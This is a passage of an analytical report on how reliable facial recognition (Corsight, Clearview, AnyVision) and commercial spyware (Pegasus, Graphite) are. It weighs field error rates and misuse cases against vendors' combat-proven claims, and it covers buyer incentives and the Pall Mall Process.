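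### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them are wanted, and the software falsely matches 0.1 percent of the rest:

99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false alerts

Even if the software recognises all ten wanted people, only 10 of the 110 alerts, or 9 percent, are correct. The seller could still truthfully say that the software raises no alert for 99.9 percent of innocent passers-by.

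That rate is realistic. The College of Policing, which issues guidance to forces in England and Wales, suggests staying below 1 false alert per 1,000 people in most situations. In six early London trials, only 8 of 42 matches were correct (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). Newer software does much better. The table below applies the laboratory's results for Corsight to the same crowd, using a threshold of 55, at which the software recognised 89 percent of listed people.

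| False alert rate | Where the rate comes from | False alerts | True alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | College of Policing's suggested limit | 100 | 8.9 | 8% |
| 1 in 5,700 | Laboratory estimate, 18,000 images | 17.5 | 8.9 | 34% |
| 1 in 57,000 | Laboratory estimate, 1,800 images | 1.8 | 8.9 | 84% |

The result also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If there is only one, the figures in the best row imply about two false alerts for every true one. At a detention camp where half of 1,000 prisoners are on the list, even the figures in the worst row imply about 445 true alerts and probably no more than one false alert. Software could therefore have an excellent record in a war even if most of its alerts on a shopping street would be false.

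### Corsight in Gaza

Corsight's first task in the war was to help identify Israelis killed or wounded on 7 October 2023. Biometric Update's *Biometrics are helping to identify victims of Hamas attack in Israel* reports that by 12 October the authorities had formally identified only 361 of 854 dead civilians. Unit 8200 then used Corsight's software in Gaza, first to look for hostages and later to find people with ties to Hamas. Soldiers carried cameras equipped with it and set up checkpoints on the roads people were using to flee.

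An Israeli intelligence officer told The New York Times (*Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, 2024) that Corsight's software struggled with grainy footage and partly hidden faces, could not always identify bodies with facial injuries, and sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. Officers added Google Photos, a free consumer service, which one of them considered better at matching partly visible faces, but they kept Corsight because they could customise it. In the month the article appeared, Corsight's president, Robert Watts, wrote on LinkedIn that the technology could cope with "extreme angles, (even from drones,) darkness, poor quality".

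The officers did not say how many searches were run or how many errors were made. The army declined to comment on its activity in Gaza, and Corsight declined to comment at all. Three of the people who spoke to the newspaper thought the programme misused time and resources. That gave them a reason to stress its faults, but they also had direct knowledge that no foreign buyer could get.

The best-documented mistake came from an error in the watchlist, not a false match. On 19 November 2023 the system correctly identified the poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint. Someone from his town had named him as a Hamas operative, but the officers said his file contained no specific intelligence to explain the connection. Abu Toha, who denies any link to Hamas, said soldiers beat and interrogated him for two days before telling him it had been a mistake. A test of the software would count this case as a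 success because the match was correct.

### Corsight in Essex

Four months after that report, Essex Police, a force east of London, bought a live facial recognition service that uses Corsight's software. Contracts Finder (2024), the British government's contract register, lists the supplier as Digital Barriers, Corsight's British partner, and the contract's value as £397,600.

Essex Police did not cite Gaza as evidence for the purchase. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists what the supplier offered during procurement: results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US Department of Homeland Security. The department's 2022 test found that the software recognised 99.8 percent of people. Essex Police also ran its own acceptance tests with officers, five days after the contract award.

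Digital Barriers (2025) then used Essex as a credential, advertising "exceptional results" from more than six months of use there when it won a place on a national list of approved suppliers. Gaza may even have hurt Corsight commercially. *Corsight's crisis*, an article by the campaign group AOAV, quotes an anonymous investor who said no venture fund wanted a link to human rights controversies, but one such source is weak evidence. The evidence for the opposite claim is also weak. Al-Khatib, who accepts the laboratory argument, says in *Militarized Industrial Policy and Israeli Surveillance Firms* that Corsight advertises "military-grade" performance to security services, but cites a civil liberties group's statement about Essex rather than Corsight's sales material.

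Unlike the Israeli army, Essex Police published a field record. By Jennings's count, 76 deployments scanned 2,586,230 faces, produced 350 alerts, four of them false, and led to 120 arrests. That is about one false alert per 650,000 faces. At the rate the laboratory estimated for a watchlist of about 2,000 images, the force's average, there would have been about 50 false alerts. The laboratory based its estimate on only seven false alerts, all involving three people, so it could easily be far off. The police count of false alerts may also be too low, since it includes only errors that somebody discovered. The total number of faces may include some people several times because they passed a camera repeatedly.

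The four errors are more informative than the rate. In October 2024 someone had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original picture, and Corsight changed the software to reject such images. In August 2025 the software still accepted another tiny picture. Five days later, someone who closely resembled a wanted person scored 55.19, barely above the threshold of 55. Three days after that, the system matched a passer-by to a side view of a missing child with a score of 75.46. No false alert had scored above 61 in the laboratory, but the watchlist there consisted of custody-style photographs, so the test was unlikely to reveal the weakness that field use exposed.

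Essex Police then paused its use of the system. Jennings links the pause to the false alerts of August 2025 and to a Cambridge University study, while Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) cites only the study. After deployments resumed in April 2026, Corsight announced 353,000 scans, 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Officers intervened after 143 of the alerts, so if nobody checked the identities behind the other 30, the claim of no false matches covers only the people officers stopped.

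### How many wanted people it misses

A field record cannot show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised, because the police do not know those people were there. To measure this, the Cambridge researchers hired 188 actors, put them on a watchlist and sent them past the cameras in February 2025. The system recognised 50.7 percent of them at the threshold Essex Police used, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

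The published hit rates for Corsight's software are 99.8, 89 and 50.7 percent. The tests may have used different versions of the software, and their conditions differed. The laboratory filmed on bright summer days, told its volunteers not to look down at their phones, and took their watchlist photographs the same day, whereas real watchlists contain pictures that are years old. Even in the laboratory's footage, the rate varied from 84 to 93 percent between filming days. A force that wants to know how many suspects it will miss should probably give more weight to the Cambridge figure, because it comes from a police force's own deployment.

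The Cambridge study also found that the system correctly recognised Black people more often than white people, by about 10 percentage points. The laboratory found a gap in the same direction, with 94 percent of Black men and 86 percent of white men correctly recognised, but it was not statistically significant. Corsight says it has since reduced the disparity, so the current software may differ from what either team tested.

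False alerts are the more serious concern for someone who is not wanted by the police. Essex Police wrote that neither study found the software disproportionately misidentifying people. That is true at a threshold of 55, where the laboratory had too few false alerts to detect a difference, but at 50 and below the difference was significant. At 45, with the full watchlist, the software falsely matched Black women on 5 percent of their walks and white women on none. The ethnic make-up of the watchlist can affect these differences, and Essex Police does not routinely record it.

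Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, accused the force of deploying a system it "had not even tested". That overlooks the acceptance tests, but the two independent studies came only after the force had begun scanning crowds. Essex had also cited a threshold found suitable in a test of software from a competitor, NEC, although scores from different products are not comparable. NEC Software Solutions later won the police contracts to equip ten mobile units available to every territorial force in England and Wales.

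### AnyVision and the West Bank

Israel was using facial recognition on Palestinians long before the war in Gaza. Amnesty International has described two military systems in the West Bank. Blue Wolf is a smartphone app that soldiers use to photograph people and add them to a database. Red Wolf scans faces at checkpoints in Hebron, and the results help determine who may pass. As far as is publicly known, neither is an AnyVision product.

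AnyVision's software ran at the larger crossings through which Palestinians enter Israel. In 2019 NBC News reported that the company also took part in a secret surveillance project deeper in the West Bank. Microsoft, which had invested in AnyVision that year, commissioned an audit led by the former US attorney general Eric Holder. In March 2020 the two companies announced that the auditors had confirmed that the software was used at the crossings but had found no evidence that it powered a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank.

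Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in facial recognition companies, saying that a small shareholder has too little control over how customers use sensitive technology. The audit examined where the software was used, not how well it worked, and the announcement gave no error rate for the crossings. AnyVision renamed itself Oosto in 2021 and focused on customers such as casinos and shops. There is no public sign that these customers chose the company because of its work at the crossings, which had led Microsoft to sell its stake.

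### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Clearview's users upload a photograph and receive similar faces from a database of pictures collected from the public web, including Russian social networks. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, offered the service to Ukraine for free in March 2022. Within about a month, the company had opened more than 200 accounts at five Ukrainian agencies, which had run over 5,000 searches, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Officials used the searches to identify dead soldiers and prisoners of war and to check travellers' papers.

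Ukrainian officials soon reported more than 8,600 Clearview searches on dead or captured Russians alone, according to FindBiometrics. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database* later relayed a figure of more than 230,000 identified Russian soldiers and a deputy minister's description of Clearview as Ukraine's "secret weapon". Ton-That gave journalists emails from Ukrainian agencies confirming Ukraine's use of Clearview, and he kept discussing it in interviews.

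These figures show that people used the service heavily and evidently found it helpful. None came with an error rate, and it is unclear how often anyone confirmed an identification by other means. This matters because a larger database is more likely to include the right person, but also more likely to include a stranger the software mistakes for them. Even if the software confused two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, a search of 20 billion pictures would return about 20 pictures of the wrong people, and a search of 40 billion would return about 40.

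American agencies were Clearview customers before the war in Ukraine. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract in 2020. In September 2025 it awarded another, worth about $3.75 million, which it said was for cases of child exploitation and assaults on officers. Customs and Border Protection agreed in February 2026 to pay $225,000 for a year's access. Neither agency publicly gave Ukraine as a reason, so these contracts are not evidence that the war improved Clearview's reputation, though it may have.

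### How many false matches are tolerable

Staff identifying the dead can accept many false candidates because they have time to check papers, tattoos or DNA. A list of ten faces is useful to them if it includes the right one. But if somebody contacts a family without checking, they could tell a mother that her living son is dead. When an interviewer for The Record asked Ton-That about Ukraine's volunteer IT Army notifying Russian families of deaths as propaganda, he replied that officials had told him this was not their procedure, but that in war "those things can happen".

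At a military checkpoint, a missed match may let an attacker through, so commanders have a reason to set a low match threshold and accept more false alerts. The people wrongly detained as a result have no say in that choice. A missed match can also harm innocent people. Amnesty reports that Red Wolf denies passage to people it cannot find in its records, so a resident the software fails to recognise may be unable to get home.

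Police have more reason to set a high threshold, since nearly everyone they scan on a street is innocent and a missed suspect can often be arrested another day. But Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, told Essex that going above 55 risked missing dangerous offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would raise the identification rate by 1.7 percentage points, which he thought might not justify the extra false alarms. Even an honestly reported error rate from Gaza would therefore be of little use to a police force without the threshold and the watchlist size.

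### What NIST's tests measure

NIST tests algorithms from many companies on the same sets of images. It knows who is in each picture, so it can count both misses and false matches. Outsiders can't do that for Corsight's use in Gaza or Clearview's in Ukraine. The 16 top-ranked algorithms miss fewer than 1 percent of people when the false positive rate is held at 0.3 percent, according to Policing Insight. That rate would produce about 300 false alerts in the crowd of 100,000, so a police force would need a stricter setting and would miss more people.

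The results that Corsight supplied to Essex came from a different kind of NIST test, which compares pairs of pictures. At a common threshold, the software wrongly matched 11 in 10,000 pairs of Black women and 5 in 10,000 pairs of white women. Jennings reports the difference, 6 in 10,000, as the lowest of any algorithm at the time. But the rate for Black women is also more than twice the rate for white women. If a stricter threshold made both rates ten times lower, the difference would shrink to 0.6 in 10,000, but Black women would still be more than twice as likely as white women to be wrongly matched.

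A rate per pair also looks much safer than it is. On a street, the software compares each passer-by with the entire watchlist. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 pairs and with 2,000 pictures on the list, the chance of at least one false match, if the comparisons were independent, would be

1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86

At that setting, 86 percent of innocent passers-by would set off an alert. Essex uses a far stricter setting, but a buyer who mistook the rate per pair for a rate per person would badly misjudge the product.

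NIST's comparisons of stored images don't account for van-mounted cameras, crowds, thumbnails uploaded by mistake or officers' decisions about whether to believe an alert, and they can't show whether a person belongs on the watchlist. Sellers can exaggerate these results, much as they exaggerate a product's record in war. When Corsight announced that its software could recognise people in helmets and face coverings, an executive cited an error rate of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Corsight AI's Fortify facial recognition can now identify individuals wearing helmets* found support for that figure in a NIST test, but not for partly covered faces.

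## Spyware: Pegasus and the claim of lives saved

NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the spyware Pegasus, says its customers have caught terrorists and criminals and saved lives. Outsiders can rarely examine the cases, because the agencies that use commercial spyware keep nearly all of their results secret. There is also no public test of such spyware comparable to the one in Essex, where researchers sent hired actors past cameras to find out how many wanted people the cameras missed.

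An operator who gets Pegasus onto a phone can read its messages, copy its photos, follow its location and turn on its microphone and camera, usually without the owner noticing. Encrypted apps such as WhatsApp offer no protection, because the spyware reads messages on the phone after the app has decrypted them.

A seller can demonstrate all this on a phone the buyer brings. But the spyware depends on flaws in the phone's software that Apple or Google may fix in the next update, so a successful demonstration is weak evidence that it will still work months later. Larger agencies can run longer trials. The FBI bought a Pegasus licence in 2019 and later confirmed that it had tested the product, though it said it had never used it in an investigation. Even a long trial shows only that the spyware works on phones the agency chose for testing, not whom its officers will spy on later.

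### Secret successes

NSO executives told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in 2019 that Pegasus had saved tens of thousands of lives. They did not publish the cases behind the number. Customers have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since explaining how they caught one suspect could help others avoid capture. Some of the successes are probably real. The New York Times reported in 2022 that European investigators had used Pegasus to stop terrorist plots and break up a child-abuse ring with suspects in more than 40 countries. But calculating lives saved from arrests requires estimating what the suspects would have done and whether the police would have caught them without Pegasus.

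NSO's most famous success story is the capture of Joaquín Guzmán, the Mexican drug lord known as El Chapo. Shalev Hulio, then NSO's chief executive, told 60 Minutes that the authorities had to intercept a journalist, an actress and a lawyer to catch him. Parts of this fit the public record. Mexico was an early Pegasus customer, and after Guzmán's arrest in January 2016 its attorney general said that his contacts with an actress had helped investigators find him. But neither NSO nor Mexico has published records showing that Pegasus intercepted those contacts. Many of the calls that prosecutors played at Guzmán's trial in New York came instead from a technician who had built his encrypted phone network and gave the FBI access to it.

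Hulio acknowledged that the three people were not criminals themselves. Spying on them may have been justified, depending on Mexican law and on what officers did with conversations that had nothing to do with Guzmán. Other Mexican targets are much harder to defend. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, provided some of the early evidence of misuse when it found that journalists, lawyers and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks in Mexico had received messages with Pegasus links.

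After Hamas took about 250 hostages on 7 October 2023, Bloomberg reported that Israel's security services had enlisted NSO and other spyware companies to help track them. NSO was trying to get out of American trade restrictions, and in November its lawyers cited the Hamas attack when they asked for an urgent meeting with the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken. Pegasus may well have helped the search, but outsiders know of NSO's role mainly from unnamed sources, and there is no public account of which hostages it helped to find. Even a confirmed rescue would not have addressed Washington's objection, which concerned what other customers had done with NSO's products.

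NSO may know little about its customers' results. The company has long said that only customers operate Pegasus and that its employees cannot see the intelligence those customers collect. If so, it relies on customers to tell it about successes, and they have little reason to report that they spied on a political rival.

Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, disputes NSO's account. In December 2026 he wrote that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government's services had collected by eavesdropping on him and others (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO did not respond to requests for comment. Tusk was a target and is accusing political opponents, so his claim alone is not enough to establish this. Amnesty International, which has analysed internal NSO documents, says the company runs the infrastructure that delivers the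 spyware and relays its data, and that it monitors customers' systems. That would give NSO some view of how customers use Pegasus, but it does not prove that employees read Tusk's messages. Buyers worried about such access have no independent audit to consult, and a trial on test phones would be unlikely to reveal it.

### What investigators found on phones

In 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages that contained a link and promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He passed them to Citizen Lab. Its researchers had already compiled a list of internet domains they associated with NSO but did not know how customers used them. A Citizen Lab researcher told the podcast Darknet Diaries that Mansoor's message was "a godsend" because it gave them an actual person receiving the links.

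In 2021, journalists obtained a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected. NSO denied that it was a list of Pegasus targets. Amnesty's technical team examined 67 phones from the list and found traces of Pegasus on 37, of which 23 showed a successful infection and 14 an attempt. The traces are strong evidence that those 37 phones were targeted, but they don't show that 55 percent of the people on the list were targets, because the team could examine only the phones of people whom journalists had identified and who agreed to hand them over.

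Later that year, news emerged that someone had used Pegasus against nine US State Department employees. Schneier's *NSO Group's Pegasus Spyware Used Against US State Department Officials* quotes NSO's statement that it had no indication its tools were used, but had cancelled access for the relevant customers and would investigate because of an inquiry from Reuters. The statement shows that NSO could cut off a customer, and suggests that its own controls had not caught the problem before journalists asked.

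In September 2026 Citizen Lab confirmed its first Pegasus infection of the year, in Serbia (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*). The SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group, said the country was experiencing its largest wave of spyware surveillance yet. By October the confirmed and suspected targets included a university rector who supported anti-government protests and a prosecutor who had investigated a Trump-linked property development, according to *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026).

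Apple also warns users when it detects an attack. Starks (2026) reports in *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections* that one round of warnings in October 2026 went to people in 99 countries. Apple does not name the attacker, and some recipients may have been suspects in a lawful investigation. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab cautioned that a user who gets no warning may still have spyware on their phone.

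All this evidence comes from a very selective sample, because activists take their phones to Citizen Lab for testing and drug traffickers do not. It proves that misuse happens but cannot show how common it is. An NSO lawyer told the European Parliament in 2022 that customers targeted about 12,000 to 13,000 people a year. If 1 percent of those cases were misuse, that would be 120 to 130 people a year. Most uses could therefore be legitimate, as NSO claims, even if its critics are right about every case they have documented.

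### A better product can do more harm

A buyer has good reason to doubt that a drone such as the HX-2 works. Pegasus usually does work, and part of the proof is that investigators found it on the phones of journalists and activists.

Greater reliability can even increase the harm from spyware. Suppose an agency targets 1,000 people, including 50 journalists and opposition politicians with no connection to any crime. If the spyware works on 80 percent of phones, the agency gets into 40 of those 50. If an improved version works on 98 percent, it gets into 49. Better guidance may keep a drone from hitting the car next to its target, but more reliable spyware does not protect people who should not have been targeted.

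A police chief who hears that Pegasus caught a terrorist learns something about what the product can do, but not whether it is safe. One agency could use it safely while another used the same version to win an election. Safety depends on who may approve a target, whether a judge sees the request, how long the surveillance lasts and whether anyone checks afterwards.

### NSO in Washington and in court

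In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to export goods or technology to anyone on the list. *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (Techdirt, 2021) explains that the department applies a "presumption of denial" to these two companies, so it will normally refuse a licence. The department found that they had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and others, but it did not find that Pegasus was ineffective. The listing does not forbid other countries to buy Pegasus, but it makes American technology harder for NSO to obtain and shows cautious buyers that the US government disapproves of the company.

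WhatsApp had sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. The case gave outsiders sworn evidence of a kind that NSO's success stories lack. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO was liable, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton later considered the punitive award excessive and cut it to about $4 million, according to Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. Other reports give $4.4 million because they include the compensation. She allowed punitive damages of nine times that sum:

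$444,719 + 9 × $444,719 ≈ $4.4 million

The injunction that came with the ruling was probably more serious for NSO than the damages. It bars the company from targeting WhatsApp's users, and NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business.

In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of sending users links to malicious websites and testing its products on WhatsApp accounts and groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta files suit against Israel's NSO Group for targeting WhatsApp*. Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the motion concerned 23 accounts, but that Meta withheld the technical markers it had used to link them to NSO. Revealing the markers could have helped attackers avoid detection.

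Hamilton refused the request in October. Meta had relied on testimony from one of its own security engineers, and she found that it had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail of its evidence, as Smalley reported in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026). She decided only that the evidence was not clear and convincing, so the ruling does not exonerate NSO. Meta's reason for secrecy was as good as the one intelligence agencies give, but it still could not prove its case without the details. A government that buys Pegasus because of undisclosed successes is accepting weaker evidence than Hamilton required.

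In October 2025, NSO confirmed that US investors had taken control of the company. The film producer Robert Simonds reportedly led the group. The next month, NSO appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman. These American connections may help NSO argue in Washington for relief from sanctions, but it was still under them in July 2026. That month, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) described fears that NSO would use a diplomatic initiative to rehabilitate itself.

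### Paragon, the restrained alternative

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli company, marketed its spyware Graphite as a more careful product. Industry sources told Forbes in 2021 that Paragon was trying to set itself apart by promising access to messaging apps instead of complete control of a phone (quoted in Schneier, *Paragon*, 2021). *Cyberweapon manufacturers plot to stay on the right side of US*, a Financial Times article, reports that Paragon sought Washington's favor early, taking advice from prominent Americans and raising US venture capital before it approached any customers. The US government eventually became a client.

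This was a claim about safety, which most sellers of combat-proven products do not make, and events in Italy tested it. In January 2025 WhatsApp disclosed that someone had used Paragon's spyware to target about 90 of its users, including an Italian journalist and members of an Italian group that rescues migrants at sea. Freedom House's *How the Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* says an Italian official reportedly admitted that the intelligence services had authorised the spyware's use against some of the targets.

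Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence services were both Paragon customers. A parliamentary committee concluded in June 2025 that they had lawfully spied on the activists, but it found no evidence that they had targeted the journalist. Paragon said it had offered to help find out who did, and that it ended its Italian contracts after the government declined. The Italian side gave a different account of how the contracts ended. Paragon's willingness to drop a customer counts in its favour, but it acted only after WhatsApp had discovered the attacks. A government that believes it followed the law also would not call the surveillance of the activists misuse.

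In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract for Graphite in September 2024. The Biden administration soon paused it to check whether it complied with a 2023 order restricting federal use of risky commercial spyware, and ICE lifted the pause in August 2025. CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* (2026) describes Graphite as able to covertly take control of a phone and collect messages, photos and location, which is much more than access to messaging apps. Paragon may have expanded the product since 2021, or one of the two descriptions may be imprecise.

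Shaw (2026) reports in *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase* that Senator Peters wanted to know whether ICE had used Graphite inside the United States. According to Republika's *Imigrasi-Bea Cukai AS Beli Spyware yang Bisa Ambil Alih Ponsel* (2026), ICE also has to explain whether anyone independent checks the product's updates. That question is sensible because an update could let a limited product copy everything on a phone, with no change of name.

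The Italian affair does not seem to have hurt Paragon's owners much. The American investment firm AE Industrial Partners bought the company in 2024 and merged it with REDLattice, a US cyber contractor. *Virtue or Vice?* (Citizen Lab, 2025) lists a former senior CIA executive and a former US Army chief of staff on the board of a company linked to REDLattice. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) puts the two businesses' combined revenue at $267 million for the year to June 2026, up 29 percent, but the figure does not separate spyware from their other work. The group plans to list on Nasdaq around the end of 2026. It will then have to publish more about its finances, but securities law does not require it to disclose whose phones its customers hack.

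### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools and irresponsible trade in them. In April 2025 the participating governments agreed on a voluntary code, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). About 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools, according to a British intelligence estimate that Panagiotopoulos cited in July 2026.

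The code is largely about buyers. Governments that support it agree to assess whether a seller respects human rights and the rule of law, and to use spyware only where necessary for lawful purposes, such as investigating serious crime. They should record who authorised its use, and a court, parliament or other independent body with the means to understand the technology should review that use. These are the right subjects for a product whose safety depends on its user. The wording is weaker on sanctions and reporting. Governments commit only to "exploring opportunities" for excluding irresponsible sellers from public contracts and for reporting on oversight. The code contains nothing about checking a seller's claims of past success.

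Twenty-five states supported the code by late April 2025, including the United States, Germany and Italy. The UK government had added Latvia and Belgium by October. Poland, Hungary and Greece also signed, although all three have had serious spyware scandals. Israel and India, where important sellers are based, do not take part.

In November 2026 governments adopted a second set of guidelines, this time for companies. Under these, sellers should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 43 countries attended the conference but only 14 governments endorsed the text, and that companies face no penalty for ignoring it. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026)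 reports that rights groups had asked for more, including mandatory kill switches that would let sellers disable the spyware.

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, objects to the whole approach. She told Panagiotopoulos that the process moves governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. That is a danger if "responsible use" becomes a label any customer can claim. Alexandra Paulus of the German research institute SWP is more hopeful, because drafting the code led governments to debate their own use of these tools for the first time. But she warns that the code will remain a declaration of intent unless there is a way to hold states to it.

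People who have found spyware on their phones still struggle to learn who put it there. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes years of legal battles in Europe in which governments cite national security and provide few answers. Poland has gone furthest towards an answer. In December 2026, its prosecutors charged nine people over the use of Pegasus. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, told Starks that states are taking steps at home but have no common way to report or track them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether any of the 27 signatories has rejected a spyware seller because of the code.

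## Whether buyers reward speed or reliability

Ukraine's security service, the SSU, stopped using Altius drones because they kept losing their radio link and missing targets, which hurt its own operations. Governments kept using Pegasus spyware after investigators had found it on the phones of journalists and activists. Pegasus mostly did what those governments wanted, and the people harmed were others. This suggests that buyers reward reliability when they can see a product's failures and are harmed by them. Otherwise, a seller may profit from delivering an unfinished product early.

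| Product and claim | Who used it | Who paid | Who bore the errors | Did failures become known? | What buyers then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot: 96 percent success in 1991 | Army crews | Mainly the US | People under Scud attack | Yes, after audits in 1992 | US Army kept and upgraded it |
| Bayraktar TB2: victories in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh | Several armies, later Ukraine's | Mostly the users' governments | Forces that relied on it | Yes, from wreckage and officials | Ukraine largely withdrew it from attack missions; other countries kept ordering |
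| HX-2: "Ukraine-proven" | Ukrainian crews | Germany | Ukrainian crews | Yes, through leaks | Ukraine reportedly held off new orders; Germany ordered, subject to qualification |
| Altius: "battle-ready" | SSU and Ukrainian navy | Partly foreign donors | Ukrainian forces | Yes, through the press in 2025 | SSU stopped using it; Britain and the Pentagon bought more |
| Ukrainian interceptors: record against Shaheds | Ukrainian crews | Ukraine, later Gulf states | People under drone attack | Partly; Ukraine claims over 60 percent success | Gulf states ordered them |
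| Corsight: works in darkness and at extreme angles | Israeli intelligence in Gaza | Israel | Palestinians wrongly flagged | Yes, through unnamed officers | Officers kept it and added Google Photos |
| Corsight: "exceptional results" in Essex | Essex Police | Essex Police | Passers-by | Yes, police published them | Police paused its use, then resumed |
| Pegasus: tens of thousands of lives saved | Police and intelligence agencies | Their governments | Journalists, activists and others | Yes, through outside researchers | US restricted trade with NSO; other governments kept using it |

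### When it pays to sell early

Suppose a company can sell an unfinished product now or spend another year improving it. Let G be the sales it gains by being early, q the probability that buyers learn of the failures, and L the sales it then loses. Selling early pays when

G > q × L

Suppose G is €20 million and L is €50 million, both invented figures. A front-line unit sees every failure, so q is 1, and selling early leaves the company €30 million worse off than waiting. A distant buyer who sees only the company's footage may have a 10 percent chance of hearing about the failures. The expected loss is €5 million, so selling early leaves the company €15 million better off on average. With these figures, selling early pays whenever q is below 40 percent.

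The company need not be dishonest. It may believe in the product and fully intend to fix it, and the calculation is the same.

L can also be small when everyone knows about the failures. If a product harms bystanders but few customers mind, the company might lose only €5 million in sales, and selling early would be profitable even with q at 1. Pegasus is close to this case. Researchers have published evidence of its misuse since 2016, but that evidence gives an agency that wants to spy on a journalist no reason to switch products. The US government's trade restrictions and WhatsApp's lawsuit did hurt NSO, but that pressure didn't come from its customers.

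A front-line unit may also forgive early failures if the company fixes them quickly. If this forgiveness reduces L from €50 million to €10 million, selling early pays even though the unit sees every failure. The crew near Pokrovsk that wanted to keep working with Helsing, despite the HX-2's faults, had watched the company improve its earlier drone.

### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

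The market can be expected to correct quickly when the people who use a product also choose it, and slowly when the buyer is far away or the harm falls on civilians, suspects or dissidents. Altius fits the slow case well, since Britain and the Pentagon announced further purchases after the SSU had stopped using it. But those buyers may have seen test data or improved versions that the public has not, so the order of events doesn't prove they were unaware of the failures.

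According to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, Chinese CH-4B armed drones operated by Jordan, Iraq and Algeria have crashed or been grounded. Jordan sold its fleet. A distant buyer can correct its mistake once it has used the product, but by then it has paid for the first batch. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan have kept signing new contracts for Chinese arms. Takshashila describes many of China's customers as partly dependent on it, and a buyer with few alternatives may keep ordering from a supplier whose products disappoint.

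The Patriot contradicts the prediction. The US Army chose the system, used it and judged its results, yet overstated its success rate. Its crews could not see whether they had destroyed a warhead, and its programme office had an interest in reporting a high success rate. Having the user choose the system therefore helps only if the user can recognise a failure and has no strong reason to overlook it. A drone crew notices when a motor doesn't start, but an analyst who approves a wrong name from Lavender may never learn of the mistake.

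Essex Police is an exception in the other direction. False alerts harm passers-by who have no say in the purchase, not the officers who chose the software, but the force still had Corsight change it and later paused deployments. The force had commissioned or received independent studies, published its results and faced public criticism.

Buyers far from the war can also learn about failures by testing products themselves. In the Pentagon's first Gauntlet, a drone model that had gone to Ukraine in the thousands scored far below the winner. The score measured more than reliability, but the result shows that these buyers don't have to treat a combat record as the deciding evidence.

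Buyers' distance from the front line explains part of the pattern, but it matters more whether anyone measures the failures and whether the buyer faces consequences for them. Both are usually true for a front-line drone crew. A distant ministry can use testing to measure failures. When failures harm people whom the buyer does not represent, someone else usually has to impose consequences on the buyer.

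### Research on combat use and exports

Many buyers and sellers think a combat record brings in more sales. The Washington Times (2025) reported that NATO military leaders wanted new weapons to have been used successfully in combat in Ukraine. This is awkward for South Korea, which wants to expand its arms exports but has long refused to sell to countries at war. In the 2010s, a question in the French Assemblée nationale cited a report on the "DGA tested" label, which the state procurement agency gives to products that have gone through its tests. The report recommended changing the label to "tested in operational conditions", which it said buyers would find far more convincing.

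There seems to be no sound estimate of the effect's size. Saitova (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review on the Determinants of Demand and Supply*, examined 42 empirical studies for evidence on the trade in combat aircraft. The studies covered more than 80 possible influences, but only security and economic ones had measurable effects. Researchers had often concentrated on influences that were not the most important.

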